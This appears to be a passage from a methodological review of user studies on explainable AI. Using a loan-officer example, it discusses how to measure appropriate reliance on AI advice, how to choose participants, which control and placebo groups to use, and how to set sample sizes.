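Accuracy is still worth reporting, because in many jobs the explanation is meant to help people make correct decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 16 of them reported accuracy. The main weakness of accuracy as a measure of benefit is that it counts every mistake as equally bad.

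Suppose that in all 40 disputed cases in the table, the officer first wanted to refuse the loan and the AI recommended granting it. A repaid loan counts as +1, a default as −3 and a refusal as 0. With advice alone, the officer grants 15 good loans and 3 bad ones, which earns 15 − 9 = 6. With explanations, the officer grants 24 good loans and 7 bad ones, which earns 24 − 21 = 3. Accuracy rises from 72% to 77%, but the bank's earnings from these cases halve. Accepting all the AI's advice gives the highest accuracy of the three but earns 0.

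Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret alone. An officer who takes longer may be checking the advice carefully or may be confused by the chart, and one who speeds up may have understood it at once or stopped reading. It makes more sense to compare the added time with the number of additional correct decisions. If the explanations in the example added a minute to each application, the bank would spend 100 minutes to get five more decisions right, or 20 minutes for each. Raees and Papangelis list more than a dozen things that the 22 experiments measured, and decision time is not among them.

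### Following advice too often, or following the wrong advice

An officer can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate these two problems. The definition also treats all errors alike, whether the rejected advice was barely or far more likely to be right than the officer's own answer.

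Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then calculate the best result that anyone with the same reliance level could have achieved, and split the shortfall in two:

- reliance loss = ideal result − best result at the person's reliance level;
- discrimination loss = best result at the person's reliance level − actual result.

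In the loan example, the ideal officer sides with the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and gets 90 cases right. With advice alone, the real officer sides with the AI in 18. If the AI were right in all 18, the officer would get 78 cases right, so the reliance loss is 12 cases. The officer actually gets 72 right, so the discrimination loss is 6. With explanations, the officer sides with the AI in 31 disagreements. The officer could then get at most 89 cases right but actually gets 77, so the reliance loss is 1 and the discrimination loss is 12.

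The explanations raised the officer's reliance from 45% to 78%, close to the ideal 75%, but made the officer worse at choosing when to rely on the advice. Relying on it in 31 disagreements picked at random would have given 75.5 right answers on average, only 1.5 fewer than the officer got. With advice alone, the officer got 3 more cases right than random picking would have given on average.

The two losses have different remedies. Someone who follows the AI too rarely may only need to know how often it is right, but someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs help judging each case, which most explanations are meant to provide.

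Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and found that most of the shortfall in people's results came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it more than was ideal, but this lowered their results very little.

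Guo and colleagues also re-examined the experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that, in every condition, they would have done better by always accepting its advice. Even an ideal combination of person and AI would barely have improved on that. The experiment could show whether explanations helped people, which they did, but it was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together could do better than the AI alone.

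### Limits of the reliance measures

The score of 90 in the loan example assumes that someone could spot all of the AI's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors are random, with no sign that a person could notice. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is meant to allow for this, because its ideal decision-maker knows only how likely the AI is to be right in a given kind of case. Guo and colleagues often had too few similar cases to work out that likelihood, so they had to use upper and lower estimates.

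Both approaches require people to answer before they see the advice, which changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to their first answer, and that this could explain why so few of their participants switched when the advice was right. Thinking about a case first can also make people less likely to accept bad advice. A doctor whose software shows a diagnosis as soon as the scan opens doesn't have that protection, so an experiment that asks for first answers could make the software look safer than it is. Researchers could instead use data from people who worked without advice to predict what participants would have answered, but that is also an approximation.

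The counts can also be very small. In the loan example, relative self-reliance depends on 10 cases out of 100, and a more accurate AI would leave even fewer. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right 86% of the time. Even then, each person got wrong advice after a correct first answer only about four times. Choosing cases this way is sensible for studying resistance to bad advice, but the accuracy figures from such an experiment don't apply to normal use.

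Researchers also use the same words for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments measured reliance mainly by whether the final answer followed right or wrong advice, while another 10 used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured how far the AI dominated the person, for better or worse. In the loan example with advice alone, the officer ends up following 13 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, so overreliance is 65%. In 10 of those 20 cases the officer was right at first, and switched to the wrong answer in three. Counting only those 10 cases, overreliance is 30%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the same three mistakes by all 40 disagreements, which gives 7.5%. With explanations, the three figures are 85%, 70% and 17.5%. Overreliance rises on all three measures, but anyone comparing it across papers has to check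 the denominators first.

All these formulas require an answer that is clearly right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that text from a generative model often has no single correct version, and that few studies have defined appropriate reliance for such text. Most experiments also measure only one short session, so they can't show whether people learn over a month of use when to ignore the AI. 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks unrelated to their expertise.

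## Choosing participants: how expertise, motivation and workload change the result

Lay volunteers can stand in for loan officers only if both groups would use an explanation in much the same way. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments and arranges what they measured in a chain. The explanation affects what a user perceives, which affects what the user does, which affects the outcome. People can differ at every link. One officer can't make sense of the chart. Another understands it but has thirty more files to get through. A third reads it carefully but knows too little about lending to see that it points to a mistake.

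### Domain expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge of the task itself, such as which applicants tend to repay. It should matter because experts have something to check an explanation against. If a chart shows that the length of the loan pushed the risk up, an experienced officer may know that people in the applicant's trade always borrow over long periods. A volunteer mostly has to take the chart on trust. (Doctors and patients are probably the extreme case.)

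The obvious way to test the effect of expertise is to give experts and novices the same cases and explanations. Such comparisons can't be common, since so few explanation papers test domain experts. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites a related study in which people predicted re-offending. In that study, Wang and Yin (2022) found that feature attributions helped more with understanding and well-judged trust when people already knew something about the subject.

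Recruiting professionals doesn't guarantee that participants will be skilled at the experimental task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments with people who work in the relevant industry. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments in major cities from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. Agents who worked without explanations came within 10% of the real price, which counted as correct, 10.8% of the time. They were not experts at this task, though they may have been good at their jobs, since an agent who knows one city's market may know little about another's.

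For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 200 people in finance and insurance to predict whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Half of the borrowers had defaulted. In a preliminary test, people got roughly 56% of these loans right, not much better than chance, although the researchers had deliberately included many hard ones. Anyone who wants to report results for experts should therefore measure how well participants do the task without AI.

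### Confidence in one's own ability

Both experiments were designed to test whether explanations change how people judge their own ability. Someone who overrates their own judgement will keep cases that they should hand over to the AI. The researchers distinguish two ways of being right about oneself:

- calibration = stated confidence − share of cases the person actually gets right, which should be close to zero;
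- resolution = how far a person's confidence is higher on the cases they are likely to get right than on those they are likely to get wrong.

Some of the estate agents, chosen at random, first saw charts of how each feature affected the AI's price predictions in general. The rest saw no explanation. All the agents stated how often they expected to be right, then decided for each of four apartments whether to predict the price themselves or leave it to the AI, whose prediction they couldn't see. The ten best performers earned €50 each.

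The charts lowered the agents' confidence from 54.2% to 43.7% without much changing their accuracy, so they overestimated themselves by 29 percentage points instead of 43. They also delegated 54% of the apartments to the AI instead of 41%. The average error of the final prices, whether set by the agents or the AI, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. If the agents had delegated more without getting better at choosing which apartments to keep, the error would have fallen only to about €290,000, so most of the improvement came from better choices. They would have done even better by delegating everything, since the AI's average error was €114,000.

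To check whether the charts had simply taught the agents about prices, the researchers had them decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing any details of it. When agents kept that apartment, those who had seen the charts predicted its price no better than those who had not. This fits with better delegation rather than better pricing.

The study included 152 finance workers who paid enough attention, and each handled 30 loans. With explanations, they overestimated themselves by 4.2 points, down from 11.8. They also delegated slightly more (59.1% against 53.5%), and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

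This experiment also measured resolution, which is how well people's confidence separates the loans they will get right from those they will get wrong. The explanations improved it only slightly, and mostly just lowered confidence on all loans. On hard loans, confidence fell from 67.5% to 61.0%, which was an improvement because people in the preliminary test had got only 46.2% of them right. On easy loans, it fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, although people had got 80.5% of those right. The gap in confidence between easy and hard loans therefore grew from 2.3 points to 5.2, while the gap in accuracy was about 34.

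Becoming more humble helps people who start out overconfident, but it might lead people who already doubt themselves to hand over cases they should keep. Neither experiment included a group like that.

Confidence fell mainly among finance workers who said the AI's approach was unlike their own. If the effect depends on that difference, volunteers with no approach of their own may not show it at all. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the grouping relies on an answer participants gave after seeing the explanations, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The set-up also differs from most uses of explanations, because these participants never saw the AI's advice before deciding, whereas the officer who sees a 70% risk and a list of reasons has to judge a particular piece of advice.

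### Knowledge of AI

Knowing how AI works should help people read an explanation correctly and spot what it leaves out. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) studied two groups chosen to differ as much as possible in this knowledge. One was 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course who had passed a knowledge test. The other was 83 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

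All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. The first gave reasons in ordinary language. The second only announced each move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers, which were its estimates of the future reward from each possible move. The numbers could show which move it rated highest but not why.

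Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall, and the two groups did not differ detectably in how they ranked it, but they did differ on the other two robots. Students had about twice the odds of untrained participants of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. They found the numbers harder to understand than the other robot's plain announcements but still rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many students said the numbers would be useful for finding faults, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant.

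Untrained participants were impressed by the numbers for a different reason. One of them judged the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. AI training evidently didn't protect people from reading too much into numbers, and may have encouraged it.

This study recorded opinions about videos, so it can't show that either group would make worse decisions. It is still a good reason not to test an explanation on lab colleagues. A developer who tests raw scores on other developers may get an enthusiastic response that loan officers wouldn't share.

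### Need for cognition and motivation

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Psychologists measure this personality trait with a questionnaire, the short version of which has six items. Explanations take effort to use, so people who enjoy hard thinking should benefit more from them.

Cau and Spano tested this on 288 people recruited through Prolific, another site for paid online participants. Each person saw one of six versions of a loan-approval system. The first had no AI, and the second gave the AI's advice along with its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four also gave a feature attribution, a counterfactual, an if-then rule or three similar applicants. Participants practised on eight loans with feedback and then decided eight more without it. Cau and Spano split the participants at the median into high and low need for cognition.

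Among those who saw explanations, high scorers were about as accurate as low scorers. Their odds of deciding a loan correctly were 1.03 times those of low scorers, and the reported standard error implies a range of about 0.85 to 1.25. If low scorers got 60% of loans right, high scorers would get between 56% and 65%. The data rule out a large difference but not a modest one. High scorers also didn't find the task any easier, and using the full range of scores instead of two groups did not change these results.

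Cau and Spano had also expected people who dislike effort to care least about the explanations. But both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last.

Cau and Spano summarise earlier experiments on need for cognition, which had conflicting results. Millecamp and colleagues (2019) had people put together music playlists and found that explanations made those low in need for cognition more confident and those high in it less confident. Their 2020 follow-up found no such effect. This might be because users had to open the explanations themselves in the first experiment, while the explanations were always visible in the second, but that is a post hoc interpretation. In a study on nutrition, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations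 shown without a recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes and found no sign that need for cognition changed how explanations affected overreliance.

Cau and Spano suggest that differences between people fade as tasks get more complex, and Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a similar reason for their own result. This may be right, but researchers need to test it by varying task difficulty. Otherwise they can attribute any null result to a task that was too hard.

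People's attitude to the technology being tested may matter more than how much they enjoy thinking in general. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and used a browser extension to record which other pages they visited. Some participants checked the answers whatever the question, and others never did. Their prior attitudes to chatbots, including trust, predicted checking better than the properties of the answers did. The experiment tested answers rather than explanations, but the decision to check is similar. A few questions about trust before the task take very little time to ask.

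Motivation also depends on what is at stake. Cau and Spano paid participants £2.70 plus 12 pence for each correct decision, up to 96 pence, to make the task "high-stakes". A loan officer who has to account for a default has more to lose. None of these experiments compared different levels of pay, so they can't show whether someone reluctant to think hard would read the explanation carefully if the stakes were high enough.

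### Workload and time pressure

Workload is how much a person has to do in the time available, and cognitive load is the mental effort this takes. Both could easily determine whether a person reads an explanation. An officer with forty applications to review may look only at the number the AI gives, and one who reads the explanations will have less time for the applications themselves.

Cau and Spano note that studies of decisions with AI rarely measure cognitive load, so there is little evidence on how it changes the result. After each loan decision, they asked people to rate its difficulty from 1 to 7. When the AI reported high confidence in its advice, people rated the decisions as easier, and the odds that they would agree with the AI were about 3.4 times as high.

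The selection of loans shows why a feeling of ease is a poor guide. Cau and Spano deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. Its confident advice was right on two of four loans, and its unconfident advice was right on three of four. People found it easiest to decide, and followed the AI most, when it was confident, even though that advice was worse. A designer who aimed only to reduce reported effort could build a system with a similar problem.

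A rating of difficulty also doesn't test workload, because everybody had the same eight loans and no queue of others behind them. Researchers can assign workload at random, unlike personality. They could give some officers ten files for the afternoon and others forty, provide explanations to half of each group, and record how long each officer looked at each explanation. No experiment described here did anything like this, so results from people with plenty of time are still weak evidence about busy people.

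### Culture

Peters and Carman (2024) argue in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* that people in different cultures may want different kinds of explanation. They draw on psychological research showing that people in individualist societies, such as the United States, tend to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while people in more collectivist societies, including India, Korea and China, more often cite roles, norms and circumstances. For example, someone might explain a bank robbery by the robber's character (he was greedy) or his circumstances (he was poor).

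Many AI explanations are worded as if the system had a mind. Students using one learning tool read that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest referring to circumstances instead, by saying that the exercise suited most other users at the same level. They suspect that people in collectivist cultures might find explanations that refer to a mind less satisfying.

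This is a hypothesis, as Peters and Carman acknowledge. They read 206 user studies published from 2012 to 2022, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds. What holds for explanations of people may also not hold for explanations of software. Their categories are debatable too. They count a feature attribution as an explanation by internal factors because it describes how the model works, but to a loan applicant, the features it lists, such as the length of the loan and the account balance, are external circumstances.

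Their figures on who takes part in user studies are more solid. Of the 206 papers, 48% didn't report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Yet 75 of the 107 stated at least one conclusion about users or people in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only people from such countries. One unqualified sentence was enough for a paper to be counted, so some of these papers probably qualified their conclusions elsewhere. Papers with broad conclusions did not have more varied samples than papers with narrow conclusions. About 94% of all the papers gave no indication that culture might limit how far their results apply.

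Peters and Carman recommend recruiting through Prolific rather than Mechanical Turk, where about 80% of workers are American. This helps only if researchers don't then narrow the pool, as Cau and Spano did when they used Prolific but required a high level of English. When a study can't recruit widely, Peters and Carman propose that researchers briefly state which population the results cover and why.

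### Tailoring explanations to the person

If people differ in all these ways, giving each of them a different explanation seems natural. Reinhard and colleagues list tailoring explanations to diverse users among five research priorities. Cau and Spano recommend fitting explanations to personality, among other things, even though the one personality trait they tested made no detectable difference.

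Tailoring explanations to different groups helps only if the best explanation for one group is not the best for the other. A difference in the groups' overall accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose people who enjoy thinking decide 75% of loans correctly with a long explanation and 65% with a short one, while other people get 65% and 55%. The groups are ten points apart, but everyone should get the long explanation. Now suppose the first group gets 70% with the long explanation and 60% with the short one, while the second group gets 60% with the long one and 70% with the short one. The groups are equally accurate on average, but giving each group its better explanation would bring both up to 70%.

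Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) express the most direct scepticism about personal tailoring in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*. They had 149 people review comments that an AI had labelled toxic or harmless, with the ten most influential words highlighted in each. Participants had 20 minutes, then answered questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total. The researchers looked for links between eight characteristics (age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits) and how much people engaged with the task, how well they thought they understood the system, how well they actually understood it, and how much they trusted it.

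They concluded that only age and openness to new ideas were related to actual understanding. People 40 years older scored about two points lower on average. More open people also scored slightly lower, which is surprising and may well be chance. Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 possible relationships, and one or two of them would look significant at the usual threshold even if none were real. Age and the personality traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in understanding.

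This suggests that a personalised system would have little to work with, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment could not have shown whether different people need different ones. Self-rated experience with AI had no effect, but nearly everyone rated themselves near the bottom of the scale, so the result doesn't cover experts. Cau and Spano tested four kinds of explanation, but only about 24 high scorers and 24 low scorers saw each kind, enough to detect only a very large effect.

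Ehsan and colleagues picked two groups for their contrasting knowledge of AI, but neither group ranked another robot significantly above the one that gave reasons, on any of the five qualities. The groups differed over which of the weaker explanations was better.

Tailoring explanations by task still makes sense, since applicants and developers need different information. There isn't enough evidence for tailoring by personality to justify asking users to fill in a questionnaire. Age may deserve more attention than it gets, although the sensible response is probably to make the explanation clearer for everyone.

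### Whom to recruit and what to record

For most studies of decisions with AI advice, a short list of measurements is enough:

| Factor | What to record |
|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Accuracy on similar cases without AI, as well as job and experience |
| Confidence | Expected accuracy before the task, and a percentage for each case |
| Knowledge of AI | Score on a short test, since self-ratings are easy to get wrong |
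| Prior trust | Answers to a few questions before the first case |
| Workload | Number of cases, time allowed and time spent on each |
| Motivation | Pay, and what a mistake costs the participant |
| Background | Age, country of residence, nationality and home language |

Need for cognition is worth measuring only if the researchers have predicted in advance how it will change the effect of an explanation and have recruited enough people to test that prediction.

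Online volunteers can stand in for the real users when the task needs no knowledge they lack and the question is about reading the explanation, such as whether people can tell from a chart which feature counted most. They are also reasonable substitutes for members of the public, such as loan applicants, if their ages and languages are similar. They can also rule out bad designs at little expense. If volunteers with no other work to do can't follow a chart that requires no knowledge of banking, a loan officer with forty files probably won't either.

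Volunteers can't replace professionals when the explanation is meant to help by confirming or contradicting what the user already knows. They also can't show how often professionals will accept bad advice at work, where the workload and the consequences of a mistake are different. Filtering a website's volunteers by industry helps partly, but someone who works in insurance may never have assessed a loan.

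A practical compromise is to develop the explanation with volunteers and then give the same cases to a small group of the intended users, first without AI. If the two groups differ widely in accuracy, confidence or time per case, researchers should not assume that the volunteers' response to the explanation applies to the intended users. If the groups are similar, that assumption is more believable, but the intended users still have to try the explanation, because people who perform equally well alone may respond to it differently.

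## Designing the comparison: tasks, control conditions and sample size

The tasks researchers give participants and the groups they compare can change a study's result even when the explanations stay the same. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps sometimes helped but often made no difference or did harm, and that the effects depended heavily on what researchers compared the maps with.

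### Real or simplified tasks

The same review found benefits less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. That is another reason not to have doctors predict the software's output when the question is whether saliency maps help them read scans.

Simplifying a task for an experiment often means showing participants only the information the model has. A real loan officer might also know that the applicant's employer is about to close. Participants without such knowledge have little to add to the model's advice, so accepting all of it may be the best they can do. Such an experiment can show whether people follow the explanation, but not whether it helps them combine their own knowledge with the model's advice.

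A simplified task should keep whatever might change how people use the explanation, such as a time limit, the chance to look something up, or a penalty for mistakes. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed had participants and conditions little like those of real use, so the results may not carry over. Researchers reported on AIhub that when they tested popular explanation methods on the real uses that had motivated them, people did no better with the explanations.

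### The AI's accuracy and its mistakes

An accurate AI gives little bad advice, so researchers who study resistance to bad advice often pick cases on which the AI is wrong more often than usual, as Schemmer and colleagues did with the hotel reviews.

The share of wrong advice in a study can reverse the overall result. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and explanations lead people to follow right advice 90% of the time instead of 80%, and wrong advice 60% of the time instead of 40%. If half the advice is wrong, explanations lower accuracy from 70% to 65%. If a tenth of it is wrong, they raise accuracy from 78% to 85%. Researchers should report the results for right and wrong advice separately, so that a bank can recombine them using its own AI's error rate. The answer is still approximate, because people who see many mistakes may become more wary.

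The kind of mistake the AI makes matters as well as the number. If it mostly goes wrong on self-employed applicants, an officer can learn to check those, but there is no such pattern to learn if the mistakes are random. Researchers who simulate the AI have to invent its mistakes, and they can accidentally predetermine the result, for example by attaching an absurd explanation to every wrong recommendation. Using a real model's mistakes avoids this.

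### Payment and feedback

Participants decide which mistakes to avoid based on how they are paid. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether explanations helped people learn two chess tactics. In a pilot, they paid a bonus for each test puzzle solved without a mistake, and people stopped taking care once they had made one. The researchers then deducted a fifth of the bonus for each mistake instead.

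Researchers should also score answers by the same rule they use to pay participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. When the chance of a delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking earns 2 cents, so a sensible participant doesn't book. But the flight will probably be on time, so a researcher who counted only correct predictions would usually mark that choice as wrong.

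Hullman and colleagues examined 39 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, published between 2018 and 2021. In 25 of them, the experimenters judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one they used to set pay. At least 14 paid everyone a flat rate, which left participants to guess how much each kind of mistake mattered.

Feedback after each case lets participants learn how good the AI is and how to do the task themselves. It also makes the effect of the explanations harder to isolate, since people may improve without them. Immediate feedback would be unrealistic in a lending task, because a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. Cau and Spano gave feedback during practice and none afterwards, which is a reasonable compromise.

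### Telling participants enough to be right

The main complaint that Hullman and colleagues make is that many experiments have no right answer that a participant could work out. Suppose participants know that an AI predicts correctly for 80% of loan applicants, and it predicts that a particular applicant will default. Whether to believe it depends on how common defaults are:

| | Defaults are common | Defaults are rare |
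|---|---|---|
| Applicants who default, out of 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Defaulters the AI flags | 40 | 8 |
| Other applicants the AI flags | 10 | 18 |
| Correct predictions | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that a flagged applicant defaults | 80% | 31% |

A participant who is paid for correct predictions and has no other information should follow the AI's warning when defaults are common and ignore it when they are rare. Participants who don't know the default rate can't tell which to do. A researcher who then reports that they relied on the AI too little is judging them on information they were never given.

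Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from all 39 experiments. Only 10 experiments gave participants enough information to identify the best answer, and three of those did so only in some conditions. The information was also sometimes wrong, most often because researchers stated the AI's accuracy on its test data and then showed people cases on which its accuracy was different.

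Hullman and colleagues also want researchers to compare each choice with the best choice given what the person knew at the time, not with the outcome. Following advice that has a 90% chance of being right is sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong, but the usual measures of overreliance count this as an error.

Some researchers withhold information on purpose. The maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) left out the AI's accuracy, because stating it changes how much people trust the AI. This is legitimate for comparing groups. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can still show which group did better, even if participants lacked the information to do well. It can't show that either group reasoned badly. Their review therefore casts doubt on many claims about human bias, but it doesn't discredit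 most comparisons between explanations.

Apart from the explanations being tested, researchers should give every group the same information about the AI, including any figure for its accuracy. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that people who knew the AI's accuracy performed better than people who saw heatmaps. If only the group with explanations learns the accuracy, researchers may credit the explanations with an improvement that came from knowing the accuracy.

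### Separate groups or the same people

In a between-subjects experiment each person sees one version of the system, and in a within-subjects experiment each person sees all of them. The within-subjects design needs far fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, which removes much of the variation between good and bad decision-makers.

When the same people see every version, what they learn from one can affect how they use the next. A loan officer who has spent an hour with explanations that stress loan length may keep checking loan length after the explanations disappear, which would make the advice alone look better than it is. Officers also get tired or improve with practice. Researchers usually give half the participants one order and half the other, which balances out tiredness and practice. It doesn't fully correct for what people learn from earlier versions, because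 explanations may teach them something that the advice alone does not. Separate groups are safer when an explanation might teach people something lasting. The same people can see every version when the task is reading charts and earlier charts are unlikely to help with later ones.

### What each control group isolates

Imagine four randomly chosen groups of loan officers who decide the same applications:

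| What the group sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only (no AI) | 60% |
| The AI's advice (AI-only) | 72% |
| The advice with a placebo explanation | 75% |
| The advice with a real explanation | 76% |

The advice adds 12 points, text that looks like a reason adds three more, and the content of the real explanation adds one more.

A researcher who ran only the first and last groups would report a 16-point improvement from explainable AI, and readers would credit the explanations with a gain that came mostly from the advice. Leaving out the AI-only group can also make explanations look harmful. In a pilot study reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw feature-based explanations followed wrong advice 62.5% of the time, almost the same as the 62.0% for people who saw no explanation. The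 rate was 70.9% for people who saw a different kind of explanation, which showed predicted outcomes, and only in that group was there any sign that explanations increased overreliance.

Without the no-AI group, nobody can tell whether the system is worth having. If the officers in the table had got 80% right on their own, advice with explanations would still have produced better results than advice alone, but the bank would do better to switch the AI off.

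Researchers forget the placebo group more often than any other. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, trace the idea to a psychology experiment in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even when the reason meant nothing. For the loan officers, a placebo might read "The system assessed this applicant's details and calculated the risk from them." Without the placebo group in the table, a researcher would credit the content of the explanations with four points instead of one.

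*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives an example of a placebo explanation. In the study, 189 Americans chose the ages at which imaginary people should claim their state pensions. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age. One group saw nothing else. The placebo group also read, for instance, that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which was already obvious from the screen. The third group instead read a usable reason, such as that a person who will live a long time gains from waiting because the monthly payments are higher.

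The test that followed showed no explanations. In it, people who had previously read real explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 2.87 for those who had read none and 3.05 for the placebo group. Yet the placebo group was as satisfied with the AI agent as the group that had read real explanations.

These results are a reason to include both a placebo group and a no-explanation group, although some researchers have proposed using only the placebo. People given real explanations did better than the placebo group by 0.53 years, but better than the no-explanation group by only 0.35 years, a difference that fell just short of significance. They did earn significantly higher bonuses than either group. If empty explanations distract people, comparing real ones only with a placebo makes the real ones look more helpful than they are. The experimenters concluded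 that the placebo and no-explanation groups performed equivalently, but they counted differences of up to half a year as equivalent, which is more than the 0.35-year difference between real explanations and none.

A placebo should also match the real explanation in length, layout and timing. In the chess experiment, each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen. People without explanations could play uninterrupted, which gave them an advantage because speed counted towards the score. Comparing the placebo and real groups avoids this problem because both were interrupted. A list of random features would not be a proper placebo because it tells people something false about the decision.

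Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies they examined lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. A researcher who can run only two groups should usually give one group the AI with real explanations and the other the AI alone, because that comparison would help a bank with a working AI decide whether to add explanations.

### How many people to test

The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. For two separate groups of equal size, with one score per person and a two-sided test, the number needed in each is roughly:

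*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the standardised mean difference, the 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Pooled estimates of *d* from past experiments include 0.52, which takes about 58 people per group to detect, and 0.09, which takes about 1,940. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these are differences of about five points and one point.

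*Beyond Satisfaction* had 63 people per group, more than earlier placebo studies according to Shymanski and colleagues. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.5. If the true effect were 0.09, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 8% of the time. The measured effect would have to be at least 0.35 to count as significant, nearly four times the true one, and about one significant result in twelve would point in the wrong direction. A null result would also be inconclusive, since it would be compatible with anything from a modest harm to a modest benefit. A two-group experiment with adequate power to detect an effect of 0.09 would need about 3,880 participants in total. For comparison, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* pooled experiments with a total of 4,589.

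Typical experiments can detect large effects but rarely small ones. Researchers should base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would justify the time people spend reading explanations. One extra correct decision in a hundred might matter to a national lender but not to a small clinic.

Giving each person more cases can reduce the number of people needed. Suppose officers get about 70% of loans right, their true abilities vary by five points, and explanations add three points. With 20 loans each, a two-group experiment needs about 225 people per group. With 80 loans each, it needs about 90, because luck affects each score less. Bored participants could undo this gain, though. Equal groups also make the comparison more precise. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged the fat in meals, 65 people saw explanations and 19 saw only advice, which gives about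 the same precision as two groups of 29.

Excluding participants after the experiment can bias the comparison as well as reduce the sample. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues removed test attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the number of people in the test from 97 to 70, leaving 20 to 25 in each group. If explanations affect whether people give up, removing the people who gave up hides part of the effect.

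Few researchers explain how they chose their sample size. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 XAI user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found no justification of the sample size in 194 of them. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis (the kind of calculation shown above). Samples tended to be larger in papers that justified their size.

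Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers stated at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and that 127 of those 150 gave no reason for their sample size. They found no clear sign that the quantitative papers with broad conclusions had larger samples, but this result is shaky because the difference became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed. They suggest small wording changes, such as "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer".

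Low power is most harmful when researchers can also choose which results to report. Preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, limits that choice. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Jason Collins (2025), who has read hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, reports that almost none were preregistered and that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When Collins requested data and materials, about a fifth of the requests were met within a day and most got no reply. These are one reader's impressions rather than a systematic count, but Pičulin and colleagues also found that most user studies were not reproducible.

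### Language models as simulated participants

An experiment that needs 3,880 people could use a language model to simulate them, but the results would be meaningful only if the model made the same mistakes as people in the same situations. A model that did the task better than people would therefore be a poor substitute.

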